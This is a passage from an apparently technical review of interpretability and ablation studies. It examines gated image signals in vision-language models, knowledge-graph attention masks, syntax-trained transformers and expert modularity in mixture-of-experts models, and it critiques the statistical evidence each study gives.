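Raising γ slightly from zero changes the correct caption's score at the rate ⟨u⁺, v(I)⟩, where u⁺ is the gradient of that score with respect to the activations and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The wrong caption's score changes at the rate ⟨u⁻, v(I)⟩. The component uses only the image, so v(I) is the same in both cases, and subtracting gives

∂(s⁺ − s⁻)/∂γ = ⟨u⁺ − u⁻, v(I)⟩ at γ = 0

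Suppose u⁺ = (3, 1) and u⁻ = (3, −1). A signal of (1, 0) raises both scores by the same amount, so it can't help the model choose between them. A signal of (0, 1) raises the first score and lowers the second, so it is useful even though it doesn't depend on the caption. The lemma is exact within this approximation, but it doesn't imply that the gradient is zero.

Farazi and colleagues need two assumptions for that. The first is that the signal enters at image tokens, while the difference between the captions matters mostly at text tokens, so the inner product is small. The second is that whatever remains varies so much between images that it is lost in the noise of a training batch.

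A test of this result on 120 caption pairs used a model whose prefix had no gate during training. The gradient for the difference between captions was 0.67 with a standard error of 3.51, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gradient of the ordinary next-token prediction loss was −15.9 with a standard error of 6.57, so the method can detect some gradients. However, the estimate for the caption difference is too imprecise to rule out a modest gradient.

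These measurements fit the observed gates poorly. Only the third design in the table was trained on pairs of captions, and its gate fell steadily for 50,000 steps rather than stalling. The others were trained with the ordinary loss, for which the lemma doesn't predict a vanishing gradient and the measured gradient probably isn't zero. Farazi and colleagues nevertheless attribute the stall in the raw prefix's gate to a vanishing gradient, although they didn't measure the gradient on that model.

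The gate's steady fall is better evidence for their second explanation, that the signal raises the loss. Noise alone would be unlikely to push a gate in one direction for so long, and the adapter was frozen, so it can't have learned to replace the signal. But their direct estimate of how the loss curves around zero was −18 with a standard error of 1,208, which is too imprecise to be informative. They say they have characterised this cause rather than proved it.

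### Switching the signal off in two ways

Farazi and colleagues compared three conditions at test time. They left the signal at its learned strength, multiplied it by zero, or, for prefixes only, removed it along with the four token positions that held it. The relational questions come from GQA, a set of questions about photographs. SugarCrepe tests whether the model prefers a correct caption to a slightly altered one. The table shows changes from the zeroed condition in percentage points, with 95% intervals, on 1,000 items from each dataset.

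| Design | Relational questions | SugarCrepe | Relational questions, signal forced higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, stronger losses | +0.5 [−0.4, 1.3] | −0.2 [−0.7, 0.3] | × 3: +1.0 [−0.1, 2.1] |
| Bias, weaker losses | 0.0 [−0.6, 0.5] | −0.1 [−0.6, 0.3] | × 3: +0.1 [−0.8, 1.0] |
| Bias, caption pairs | +0.2 [−0.3, 0.8] | +0.1 [−0.3, 0.5] | × 3: 0.0 [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Rescaled prefix | +0.1 [−1.1, 1.3] | +1.4 [0.5, 2.3] | gate at 1: +2.6 |
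| Raw prefix | −6.7 [−8.4, −5.0] | +1.5 [0.7, 2.4] | gate at 1: −38.5 [−41.7, −35.2] |

D is close to zero for the three biases. Tripling the biases is a reasonable amplification test for the first two designs, but it is uninformative for the third because it raises that bias's strength only from 0.0002 to 0.0006. On the full set of 12,578 GQA questions, the first bias improved accuracy by 0.62 points [0.39, 0.86], so its effect is small but probably not zero.

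Forcing the gates open also did little on the other two models. On Qwen2-VL-7B, relational accuracy changed by 0.17 points [−0.21, 0.53] with a gate parameter of 1.5 and by 0.15 points [−0.24, 0.55] with a parameter of 2. On InternVL3-8B, a parameter of 2 had no clear effect in two runs and slightly worsened the loss in the third. These tests show that the content these models had learned did not help them, though better-trained content might have.

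Removing a prefix's four positions has a different effect from filling them with zeros. The rescaled prefix scored 50.6% on relational questions with the signal on, 50.5% with zeros and 53.4% with no prefix positions. Across similar designs, keeping empty positions lowered scores by 2 to 5 points. Farazi and colleagues think the adapter had learned to use the positions as a kind of prompt, and that the real content cancels this effect at full strength. With its gate forced to 1, the rescaled prefix scored 53.1%, almost the same as with no positions. A researcher who only zeroed the content would conclude that the prefix had no effect, although removing it entirely raises the score.

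### A gate of 0.005 that is effectively open

The raw prefix scored 44.0% with the signal on, 50.7% with zeros and 54.3% without the positions. Its gate strength was only 0.005, but the language model normalises each token before the first attention layer. For a token t multiplied by a small γ, the result is

γt / √(γ²r² + ε)

where r is the typical size of the token's entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If γr is much smaller than √ε, the result grows in proportion to γ. If it is much larger, the result is close to t/r regardless of γ. Farazi and colleagues put the turning point at a gate of about 0.003, so a gate of 0.005 is already past it.

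Strengthening the signal further had an erratic effect. Accuracy on relational questions fell to 36.4% at a gate of 0.01, rose to 49.1% at 0.3 and dropped to 12.2% at 1. Reversing the sign of the learned gate improved accuracy by 2.8 points [1.5, 4.2] over a gate of zero.

The same signal helps on SugarCrepe, perhaps because the model scores two captions after the same prefix. A distortion that shifts both scores equally doesn't affect which is higher, but it can easily change the next word when the model has to write an answer. Farazi and colleagues give this explanation for the contrast but don't test it separately.

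All these effects are harder to interpret because the graph received different kinds of regions in training and testing. In training, it received annotated boxes around objects. The test images have no such boxes, so Farazi and colleagues used a 6 × 6 grid of regions instead. Cells in a regular grid don't contain one another, so the graph had no nesting to represent. This mismatch might explain why training produced a gate whose sign is harmful in the tests. Regions can matter a lot, as an earlier model with an ungated raw prefix scored 34.7% on GQA without regions and 50.4% with the grid. The on condition might therefore do better with boxes from an object detector.

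### Why attention to the signal doesn't show that it is used

Attention can also be a misleading measure of use. In one model with a gated, rescaled prefix, the four prefix positions received 26% of the attention from the answer, about 40 times an even share. They still received 37.5 times an even share when filled with zeros, but only 2.2 times when the content was at full strength.

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend somewhere, often to tokens called attention sinks. The head takes in each token's value vector multiplied by the attention weight, so a token with a very small value vector contributes little even if its weight is large. *VisiPruner* (2025) found unusually small value vectors in image tokens that attract a lot of attention. Removing those tokens in one example left sink tokens in the text with about 95% of the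 attention. *See What You Are Told* (2025) blocked text tokens from attending to such image tokens, and performance barely changed.

Leaving the prefix positions empty lowers accuracy, but the attention they receive doesn't show whether the model uses the relational content.

Researchers also treat gate weights as measures of importance in models that combine several sources of information. *SpatialMind* (2026) combines shallow, intermediate and deep geometric features. Shallow features receive an average of 35.0% of the gate's weight on five low-level tasks. The paper says this confirms their importance, but an equal split among the three kinds of feature would give each 33.3%. The weights do vary by task, and deep features receive 50.7% for route planning at a later stage of the model. Still, removing each kind of feature would be a better test of its importance.

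The gate in *Looking to Learn* (2025) controls how much visual information it lets in for each word. It gives vision more weight for nouns, adjectives and verbs than for conjunctions and punctuation. This pattern is easy to interpret, since nouns, adjectives and verbs more often refer to visible things. It is evidence that the gate has learned an organised structure, but not that the model's answers depend on that structure.

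### What training with the graph changed

The graph could still have helped during training, as did the query correction, which the finished model no longer needed. Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026) claimed such a benefit in *HyperVis*, the paper that introduced the graph. A model trained with the graph scored 61.0% on GQA after they removed its prefix, compared with 57.2% for a model with only a LoRA adapter. They attributed the improvement to the geometric losses, but in their own ablation a version trained without those losses scored 60.7%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from something else.

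In *The Gate Always Closes*, Farazi and colleagues compared more variants with the signal on or completely removed. VSR is a test of true and false statements about spatial relations, and none of the variants were trained on it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Relational questions, removed | Relational questions, on | VSR, removed | VSR, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 52.9 | n/a | 66.2 | n/a |
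| Hyperbolic prefix, rescaled, no gate | 53.4 | 37.9 | 66.5 | 55.6 |
| Flat-space prefix with the same losses | 53.2 | 52.4 | 63.8 | 56.6 |
| Hyperbolic prefix without the losses | 52.3 | 49.5 | 63.4 | 55.4 |
| Learned prefix with no image information | 53.0 | 50.1 | 63.6 | 56.0 |
| Attention bias, weaker losses | 52.4 | 52.6 | 54.5 | 54.5 |

With the signal removed, no variant differed measurably from the original model on relational questions. On the full GQA test, all of them scored 2.4 to 3.8 points above the model with only an adapter. B is positive against that baseline, but the learned prefix with no image information gained 2.7 points, so the benefit can't require relational structure. The comparison relies on a single adapter-only score that appears in both papers.

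The hyperbolic embeddings represented nesting far more faithfully than the flat ones. Their containment loss ended at 0.011, while the flat version's was 61 times as high. But with the signal removed, one hyperbolic model's advantage over the flat one on relational questions was 0.23 points [−0.38, 0.83], and another's was 0.09 [−0.60, 0.77]. Adding the geometric losses to a flat graph raised accuracy by 0.87 points [0.34, 1.41], but Farazi and colleagues warn that differences between training runs could produce an effect of that size.

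On VSR, three hyperbolic models averaged 67.9% and three flat ones 65.4%. With so few runs, this difference is suggestive at best (p = 0.09).

The model trained with the attention bias scores 11.7 points below the original LLaVA on VSR, whether the bias is switched on or off. Because D is zero, an ablation alone would suggest that the bias is harmless. Something in that training run damaged the model's performance on unfamiliar spatial statements, but the bias may not be the cause, since the run hasn't been repeated and there is no adapter-only score for VSR.

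The damage from an active prefix also varies between runs and with the prefix's strength. Two models trained with the same hyperbolic recipe lost 15.5 and 7.4 points on relational questions with the prefix on. On a sample of 2,000 GQA questions, the first model showed no measurable loss at 0.3 of the trained strength but lost 12.3 points at full strength.

### Designs in which an added signal helps

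All these results concern one family of signals, computed from the image alone and added to frozen models with small adapters. Farazi and colleagues don't expect gates to close when the signal's contribution depends on the text. Their example is the LLaMA-Adapter line of models. In *LLaMA-Adapter* (2023), word tokens attend to learned prompts, and a gate that starts at zero controls how much the prompts affect the tokens. To handle images, the model combines image features with these prompts.

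Whether the model already has access to the image may matter more than dependence on the text, because text tokens in LLaVA can also attend selectively to a prefix computed from the image. LLaVA already receives the image, and the relational graph only reworks visual features from the same kind of encoder. The original LLaMA processes only text, so the adapter's visual features are its only source of information about the image. Opening a gate is much more useful when it admits information the model can't get elsewhere.

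Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoReader*, give a vision-language model estimates of camera position and depth. They first train a small network to turn this geometry into tokens from which the frozen language model can produce descriptions such as how far the camera moved. Then they freeze that network and fine-tune the language model on spatial questions. A gate computed from the question and images sets the strength of each signal:

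token = slot + gate(question, images) × geometry

The slot is a learned embedding that remains if the geometry is missing. On 1,050 questions about scenes shown from several viewpoints, this model scored 89.2% with annotated camera geometry. It scored 54.7% without the first training stage. Replacing the geometry with zeros while keeping the slots lowered the score from 89.2% to 77.2%, so D is 12 points. Shuffling the camera positions between views lowered it to 63.1%. The model benefits from correct geometry and also follows incorrect geometry, much as the HRM follows a donor's state.

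Li and colleagues report that the question-dependent gate and both training stages helped. After the first stage alone, without any training on spatial questions, the model scored only 41.4%. Skipping the first stage lowered the score by 34.5 points, which suggests that geometry is much more useful in a form the language model can already interpret. They also found that zeroing the geometric activations in 3DThinker, an earlier model trained to match the features of a 3D vision system, left its accuracy essentially unchanged.

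A signal can also help when the gate ignores the question. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, found that simply adding geometric features brought small gains for static scenes and sometimes hurt performance on moving ones. They then hid some of the ordinary image tokens during training, so that the model had to rely more on geometry. They also gave each token its own gate:

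gate = sigmoid(W[visual features, geometric features] + b)

For static scenes, neither input to this gate depends on the question. Zhang and colleagues still report consistent improvements over earlier methods. Hiding image tokens makes the geometry more useful for reducing the training loss, and the relational graph may never have been useful for that. Farazi and colleagues could check this by hiding image tokens in the same way while training their graph, starting with the gate partly open, and using detected boxes in the tests.

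## Relation parameters and syntax trees in transformers

The relational graph in LLaVA only reworked visual features that the model already received. Researchers have made similar additions using the links in a database of facts and the grammatical trees of sentences. With the database, one addition raised accuracy by more than 70 points and another didn't raise it at all. With the trees, extra training visibly changed the network but barely improved most of its scores. It is only partly true that structure helps when it restricts what a network can compute and doesn't help when it supplies information that the network already extracts.

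### Four ways to add a graph to a transformer

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a "directed by" link from a film to a person. Answering a multi-hop question requires following several links in a row. MetaQA is a large set of multi-hop questions about films, based on a graph with 43,234 entities and nine types of relation. For a three-hop question, the model chooses from an average of about 492 candidates, of which usually only one or two are right.

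RASA, a small transformer from 2026, answers these questions by letting entities attend to one another. Its developers added four components to an ordinary transformer. The adjacency mask lets each entity attend only to itself and to entities that share a link with it. Edge-type biases add a learned number for each type of relation to the attention scores. The other two, query scaling and value gating, are further learned adjustments to the queries and to the information that attention brings in. With a bias, the score between entities i and j is

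score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + b(relation between i and j)

where qᵢ is the query of i, kⱼ is the key of j, and d is the number of entries in each. The mask instead sets the score to minus infinity wherever there is no link, so the attention there is exactly zero.

The developers trained separate versions of the model with different components. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model's first choice was a correct answer. WebQSP and CWQ are sets of general-knowledge questions.

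| Version | MetaQA, three hops | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 12.9 | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Biases only | 12.9 | 49.1 | 2.1 |
| Mask only | 85.4 | 64.2 | 56.6 |
| All four components | 92.6 | 72.5 | 59.9 |

The developers call this an ablation, but they trained each version separately, so the differences measure B. On MetaQA, B is 72.5 points for the mask and zero for the biases. Adding the other three components to the mask raises the score by another 7.2 points. No version had only query scaling or only value gating, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three is responsible for that gain.

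The biases did help on WebQSP, where adding them without any mask raised accuracy by 30.4 points. The developers say the biases actively hurt on CWQ, but accuracy dropped by only 0.6 points, and they don't report variation between runs for these versions.

### Following three links

Suppose the question is who acted in films by the director of film A. The path runs from film A to director D, from D to film B, and from B to actor S. To recognise S as an answer, the model needs information about A in S's activations. With the mask, this information reaches D in the first layer, B in the second, and S in the third. It can't reach an actor more than three links from A through these three layers, so the mask rules out many wrong answers.

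Now suppose every entity has five links, there are 492 entities, and all scores are equal before any bias. With the mask, an entity divides its attention among six positions, so the right neighbour receives 1/6, or 16.7%. In the plain transformer it receives 1/492, or 0.2%. If every linked pair gets a bias of 1, the right neighbour receives

e / (5e + 487) = 0.54%

Over three layers, about 0.46% of A's signal reaches S along this path with the mask, compared with 0.000016% with the bias. The bias would have to be about 4.6 for the five neighbours together to receive half of the attention. Weighting relations therefore helps little when hundreds of unrelated entities receive most of the attention.

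Trained queries and keys can change these shares, and later layers can strengthen a faint signal, which may be how the biases helped on WebQSP. The plain transformer has a worse problem, because it receives the entities and the number of links each one has, but not the links themselves. It therefore can't tell which films D directed. Tuning didn't fix this on two-hop questions, where the plain transformer scored 0.9% with every learning rate, width and other setting the developers tried.

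The mask alone doesn't distinguish "directed by" from "written by", yet it reaches 85.4%. Perhaps the entities often make the relation clear, since a link between a film and a year almost certainly means a release date. The 7.2 points from the other components may come from cases where the entities leave the relation ambiguous, such as a person who could be a film's writer, director or star.

### No evidence of an interpretable structure in the biases

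The developers say that the learned biases concentrate attention on relevant neighbours, which makes the model's reasoning paths easier to inspect. Their evidence is attention entropy, which measures how widely attention spreads. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention, it is about 0.3 in RASA and 0.89 in the plain transformer. But the mask guarantees most of this difference, because an entity with five links can spread its attention over only six positions. The RASA figure also comes from the version with all four components, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the biases.

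We would need a different test to show that the biases had learned an interpretable structure, such as checking whether relations that matter for the questions have larger biases than the rest. Without that test, the biases may have learned very little, so the MetaQA result shows only that a component had no training benefit.

The training settings make this more likely. On one-hop questions, the full RASA model scored only 63.5%, compared with 97.9% for R-GCN, an older graph network with separate weights for each relation. With a learning rate five times higher, RASA reached 89.0%, even though it trained on 5,000 questions instead of about 96,000. A higher rate might also have helped the version with only biases.

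A second experiment seems to favour the mask but is less convincing. When the developers removed two types of relation from the graph during training and restored them for the test, RASA's two-hop accuracy fell by 7.2 points, from 59.2% to 52.0%, and R-GCN's fell by 29.2, from 78.3% to 49.1%. Because R-GCN started much higher, the two ended only 2.9 points apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 500 test questions.

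### Training a transformer to parse

Before large pretrained models, language software commonly used a parser to mark the grammatical relations between words, then passed the result to later steps. Parsers still seemed to help a little in 2019, when *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* added a parser's internal representations to four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose for all four on two datasets, with mixed results on a third.

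Harder tests gave more mixed results. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019), parser features raised a large BERT model's accuracy from 64.4% to 86.6% on sentences such as "The tourists and senators admired the athletes", which implies that the tourists admired the athletes. They lowered accuracy by 35.7 points on sentences such as "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted", which doesn't imply that anyone shouted. In that sentence, "the tourists shouted" is a complete clause, but whether it follows from the sentence depends on the meaning of "believed".

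Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, built syntax into the transformer's own weights. They first trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on English sentences with hand-annotated trees. For each word, the models predicted which word it depends on and the type of relation. BERT got both right for 89.3% of words and RoBERTa for 90.5%, which made them about as accurate as the best parsers of the time. They then trained these models on other tasks and compared them with copies that had no parsing training.

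| Test | BERT, no parsing | BERT, all weights | BERT, adapters only | RoBERTa, no parsing | RoBERTa, all weights | RoBERTa, adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| HANS | 53.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| Paraphrases | 92.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| Social reasoning | 60.7 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

Training only adapters doesn't change the original weights during the parsing stage, so forgetting can't easily explain the lack of improvement. The largest gain was 3.4 points for BERT on HANS, a set of inference problems designed so that shortcuts such as matching words fail. RoBERTa lost 2.9 points on the same test.

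Models trained on many languages gained more. Multilingual BERT's accuracy on a two-choice reasoning test in Turkish rose from 52.0% to 57.4% after it learned to parse the language. When Glavaš and Vulić instead trained it to fill in missing words in the same Turkish sentences, without the trees, it reached 56.4%. Across the four such comparisons, training without trees gave between about half and nearly all of the gain from parsing, so much of the benefit came from seeing more text in the language.

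### Already known, or the wrong kind of knowledge

Glavaš and Vulić also measured how much parsing had changed the models' activations. They ran the same sentences through a model before and after the parsing stage and put the activations from one layer in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per sentence. Their measure of similarity is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

after subtracting each column's mean. The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if one set of activations is just a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and lower if the relations between sentences have changed.

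In the first seven of twelve layers, similarity was mostly 0.9 or higher. Glavaš and Vulić think this suggests that much of the syntax was redundant, since earlier probing had recovered the approximate shape of dependency trees from BERT. But in BERT's last layers, training on parsing changed the activations about as much as training on inference did, though in a different way. RoBERTa's activations changed less.

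They therefore suggest that either the models had already learned the useful syntax or parsing taught them something new that these tasks don't need. The first explanation fits RoBERTa better, and the second fits BERT's last layers. CKA can't show which is right because it measures how much the activations changed, not what information they gained. The score would also fall if training rearranged information the model already had so that a parser could read it.

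Results on other tasks give some support to the second explanation. *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) trained BERT to divide sentences into phrases before training it on other tasks. This raised its accuracy at labelling grammatical relations from 76.2% to 79.0%, but lowered its score on COPA, a small test of reasoning about causes, from 67.0% to 57.1%. So BERT still had some syntax to learn, but learning it made BERT worse at another task.

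### Writing the trees into the training text

Syntactic language models learn grammar from the start of training. The trees become part of the text, and the model predicts brackets as well as words. "Cats chase mice" becomes something like

(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)

where S stands for the sentence and VP for the verb phrase. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, trained such models with up to a billion parameters on about 100 billion words and word pieces. An external parser provided the trees, including those for the questions and candidate answers in the tests.

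Brackets also lengthen the text, which gives the model more computation per word. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained models with one or two meaningless "pause" tokens after every word or word piece. These are the results for the largest models, where the first column is average accuracy on eleven tasks and the other two are grammar tests:

| Training text | Eleven tasks | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
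| Words only | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Trees | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Trees with doubled closing brackets | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One pause | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

B for the doubled trees is 2.68 points when compared with words alone, but only 0.08 when compared with two pauses, which make the text almost as long. Without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the pauses score slightly higher. The trees still score slightly higher on grammar, though each score comes from a single training run.

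Smaller models show clearer benefits. With 500 million parameters and 0.8 billion tokens of news, the doubled trees raised BLiMP from 72.3% to 83.7%, while two pauses raised it only to 72.7%. The model with doubled trees also wrote slightly better summaries than either pause model. In a still smaller model, shuffling the brackets among the words lowered BLiMP from 81.0% to 67.8%, below the 70.8% for words alone. The brackets therefore help with grammar only when correctly placed. Shuffling made no difference on BoolQ.

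The BLiMP advantage over plain text fell from 11.4 points to 1.3 in the largest models, as one would expect if a model with enough text learns most of this grammar without trees. But the larger models were also trained on a different kind of text, so model size and the amount of text may not be the only causes.

### Syntax alongside another solution

A network can depend on syntax and still make many mistakes that syntax should prevent. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test, such phrases described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

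The model translated 99.9% of familiar sentences correctly but only 47.0% of the new kind. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subnetwork, a subset of the trained weights that does better when the others are set to zero. The one they found kept roughly 55% to 70% of the weights in each layer and scored 91.4% on the new sentences and 99.8% on the familiar ones. So the trained weights included most of what was needed to translate the new sentences, but the weights outside the subnetwork lowered accuracy on them.

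This may overstate what the network had learned, because the search used correct translations of some of the new sentences. But Kumon and Yanaka cite evidence that choosing weights in this way teaches a network little, and they tested on sentences not used in the search. Running the same search on an untrained network would test this more directly.

To test whether the network depends on information about where phrases begin and end, they removed it. Their method is similar to the one in *Amnesic Probing*, but removes the information from every layer in turn. Accuracy on the new sentences fell sharply in the full network and almost to zero in the subnetwork. The subnetwork's score on translating single words, which needs no syntax, fell by only 4.1 points, so most of the damage was specific to syntax.

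Removing only the boundaries of phrases that describe indirect objects harmed the subnetwork much less. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork also has a solution that doesn't follow the grammatical rule. That is plausible, but this removal leaves all other phrase boundaries in place, and the subnetwork might use them to infer the missing ones.

Of the two solutions, the one that doesn't need the removed syntax seems to have developed first during training. From about epoch 200 of 500, accuracy after the removals hardly changed, while the intact subnetwork kept improving.

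Using syntax can even lower accuracy. In a harder version, the new phrases described subjects, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". The full network got none of these right, and the best subnetwork averaged 57.0%. Removing information about the boundaries of phrases that describe direct objects improved the subnetwork's accuracy, so D was negative for that information. The subnetwork had apparently tied these phrases too closely to their position in training.

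When Kumon and Yanaka added relative clauses describing both kinds of object to the training data, the full network's accuracy on indirect objects rose by about 40 points. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when they removed the syntax of those phrases, which suggests that the new examples taught the network to rely on that syntax.

### Restriction or missing information

RASA's mask restricts attention, but it also gives the model information about which entities are linked. Graphormer, an earlier graph transformer, helps separate these two effects because it lets every entity attend to every other and adds information about links and distances to the attention scores. In the RASA paper's own comparison, Graphormer scored 74.0% on WebQSP and 64.7% on CWQ, above RASA's 72.5% and 59.9%. The CWQ score is only a rough guide, but a model evidently doesn't need a hard restriction on attention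 if it receives the graph in a strong enough form.

Syntactic language models allow the opposite test, in which a mask adds a restriction but no information. Some of the models in Wang and colleagues' study received the same doubled brackets as before, but could attend only to the parts of a phrase when summarising it. Later tokens could attend to that summary but not to the words inside the phrase. At 500 million parameters, this restriction lowered the summarisation score from 23.59 to 20.67 and BoolQ accuracy from 68.4% to 65.6%, but hardly changed the BLiMP score. Giving later tokens access to the words again recovered about half of the drop in the summarisation score.

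A small amount of restriction can still be useful. A model with the mask on half of its attention heads predicted news text slightly better than one with no mask, although its summaries were slightly worse. In a 100-million-parameter model, the full mask also raised the BLiMP score by 1.8 points.

So a restriction can raise or lower accuracy. Whether the model lacks the information is a better guide to whether adding it will help. The links in a knowledge graph are arbitrary facts that a transformer can't infer from a list of entities, whereas a large language model can learn a lot of grammar from ordinary text. Even when the model lacks the information, it must be given in a form the model can use, as the biases on MetaQA show, since they also distinguish linked entities from unlinked ones.

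Another version of RASA would test this directly. Its mask would link each entity to the same number of entities as before, but chosen at random. This would restrict attention just as much, but with the wrong graph. If the restriction itself helps, this version should beat the plain transformer's 12.9%.

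## Specialised experts, modules and neurons

RASA's mask fixes in advance which entities can exchange information. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model also limits the computation available to each input, but it learns those limits during training. The model replaces an MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Some experts run mostly on Arabic text or mostly on code, which might suggest that they are the model's Arabic module or its code module. Researchers have drawn similar conclusions about single neurons that respond mainly to one kind of image.

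### Routing a token to a few experts

For a token with activation h, the router gives each expert i a score rᵢ. If T is the set of the k experts with the highest scores, then

output = Σ gᵢEᵢ(h), where gᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ)

and both sums run over the experts in T. Suppose k is 2 and three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first two receive weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the third doesn't run.

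A researcher can ablate an expert by setting its score to minus infinity. In the example, removing the first expert raises the second one's weight to 0.73 and brings in the third with a weight of 0.27. Another working expert thus responds to the same token in place of the ablated one, rather than a zero or an average being substituted. A small D therefore means only that the next experts in line do nearly as well.

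### Six families of experts in Command A+

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) applied this method to Command A+, an open-weights language model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. For each token, the model runs one shared expert and 8 chosen from 128 others.

They first compared which experts the router favours for different kinds of text. Their measure of overlap between two sets of experts, A and B, is the Jaccard index:

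J(A, B) = (number of experts in both) / (number of experts in either)

Earlier researchers had reported separate sets of language and task experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model. In that model, the overlap averaged 0.60 between two languages and 0.19 between a language and a task. If each set had 16 experts, two languages would share 12, while a language and a task would share about 5. In Command A+, the overlap was 0.49 between two languages and 0.40 between a language and a capability such as maths. The gap is 0.41 in Qwen3 and 0.09 in Command A+, but Salomone and colleagues warn that the two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the models have different numbers of layers and the texts and categories also differed.

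Overlap only describes the router's choices. To find out which experts the model depends on, they picked the 16 experts most characteristic of each of three languages and three capabilities. They registered these six families and their expected roles before ablating anything, then removed one family at a time and measured the rise in the model's loss per token. A rise of x nats (units of natural logarithm) multiplies the model's perplexity by eˣ. Perplexity is roughly the number of possible next tokens its prediction is spread across.

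A family of experts counted as a module if removing it met two conditions. First, the loss on the family's own language or capability had to rise more than it did when 16 random experts were removed, by a margin of two standard deviations. Second, the loss on any other language or capability could rise by at most a third as much as the loss on its own. A stricter version of the rule used the unfavourable ends of the 95% intervals instead of the measured values.

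| Family | Rise on its own text | Random control plus margin | Largest rise elsewhere | Elsewhere ÷ own | Module? | Module under the strict rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.24 | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.33 | Yes, barely | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.59 | No | No |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.22 | Yes | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.35 | No, barely | No |
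| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | n/a | n/a | No | No |

Only the Arabic module is robust. Removing its 16 experts raises the model's perplexity on Arabic Wikipedia articles from 8.2 to 49. In a version of the model with uncompressed weights, the effect on Arabic was nearly identical (a loss increase of 1.81 nats), but Spanish went from just passing the looser rule to just failing it. Spanish had also looked selective on a different set of texts.

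Salomone and colleagues conclude that apparent modularity in this model mostly disappears under careful measurement. That is a fair description of Spanish, but the count of one in six combines families that failed for different reasons. Removing the general-reasoning experts did less damage than the threshold set by the random control, and removing the Chinese experts clearly harmed English as well. Maths had a ratio of 0.22, slightly better than Arabic's, but failed the strict rule because its interval was too wide. Its largest effect outside maths was measured at 0.08, and the upper end of the interval for that effect had to be below 0.11. More test items might have narrowed the interval enough for maths to pass.

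The evidence against a maths module comes mostly from tests of problem solving. Removing the maths experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a set of maths problems and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But the maths set had only 25 problems, so the 16-point drop represents just four fewer correct answers.

The researchers suggest that Arabic separates cleanly because it has its own script and vocabulary, which a router can easily recognise, while maths and code share computations with general reasoning. Chinese fits this explanation poorly, since its script is just as distinctive but its family failed by a wide margin.

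The way they defined a family may also have hidden some structure. They seem to have defined each family as 16 expert numbers and removed those same numbers in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer has different weights from expert 30 in the next and may have nothing in common with it. Choosing experts separately in each layer might reveal cleaner modules. The positive control doesn't settle this, because Salomone and colleagues report only routing overlap for Qwen3 and no ablations.

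### Code experts and an underpowered null

Removing the code experts raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats, the largest such effect for any capability, and the loss on maths text by 0.62. But accuracy on HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short programs, changed by 0.00. The two measures of D therefore seem to disagree, with a large dependence in likelihood and none in accuracy.

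The accuracy result is far too weak to support that, because it comes from 60 problems and a single random seed. If four answers had changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, the measured difference would be zero with a standard error of 4.7 points, which is compatible with a true loss of 9 points. Even if no answer had changed, 60 problems couldn't rule out a loss of almost 5 points. Salomone and colleagues conclude only that the code experts process code text and also affect other text. They leave open whether the model can solve problems equally well without them.

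The two measurements might also differ because a model can get worse at predicting how a programming problem is worded without getting worse at solving it.

How often the router picked an expert was a poor predictor of that expert's importance. Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 of the experts most widely shared across different kinds of text, and MMLU-Pro accuracy fell gradually, by only about 11 points. They interpret this as redundancy. The router also automatically replaces masked experts with others, which probably limits the drop, much as later layers can compensate for an ablated attention head.

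None of these results measures how expert specialisation affects accuracy. To measure that, someone would have to train a similar model whose router prevents experts from specialising, and then compare the two models' accuracy.

### Neurons that favour one class

Image classifiers develop many neurons, even in early layers, that respond more to one class than to the rest. Ablation studies disagreed about how much these neurons matter. Some found that the most selective neurons mattered no more than others, or mattered less. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a selective neuron could lower accuracy on particular classes and raise it on others, leaving the average unchanged.

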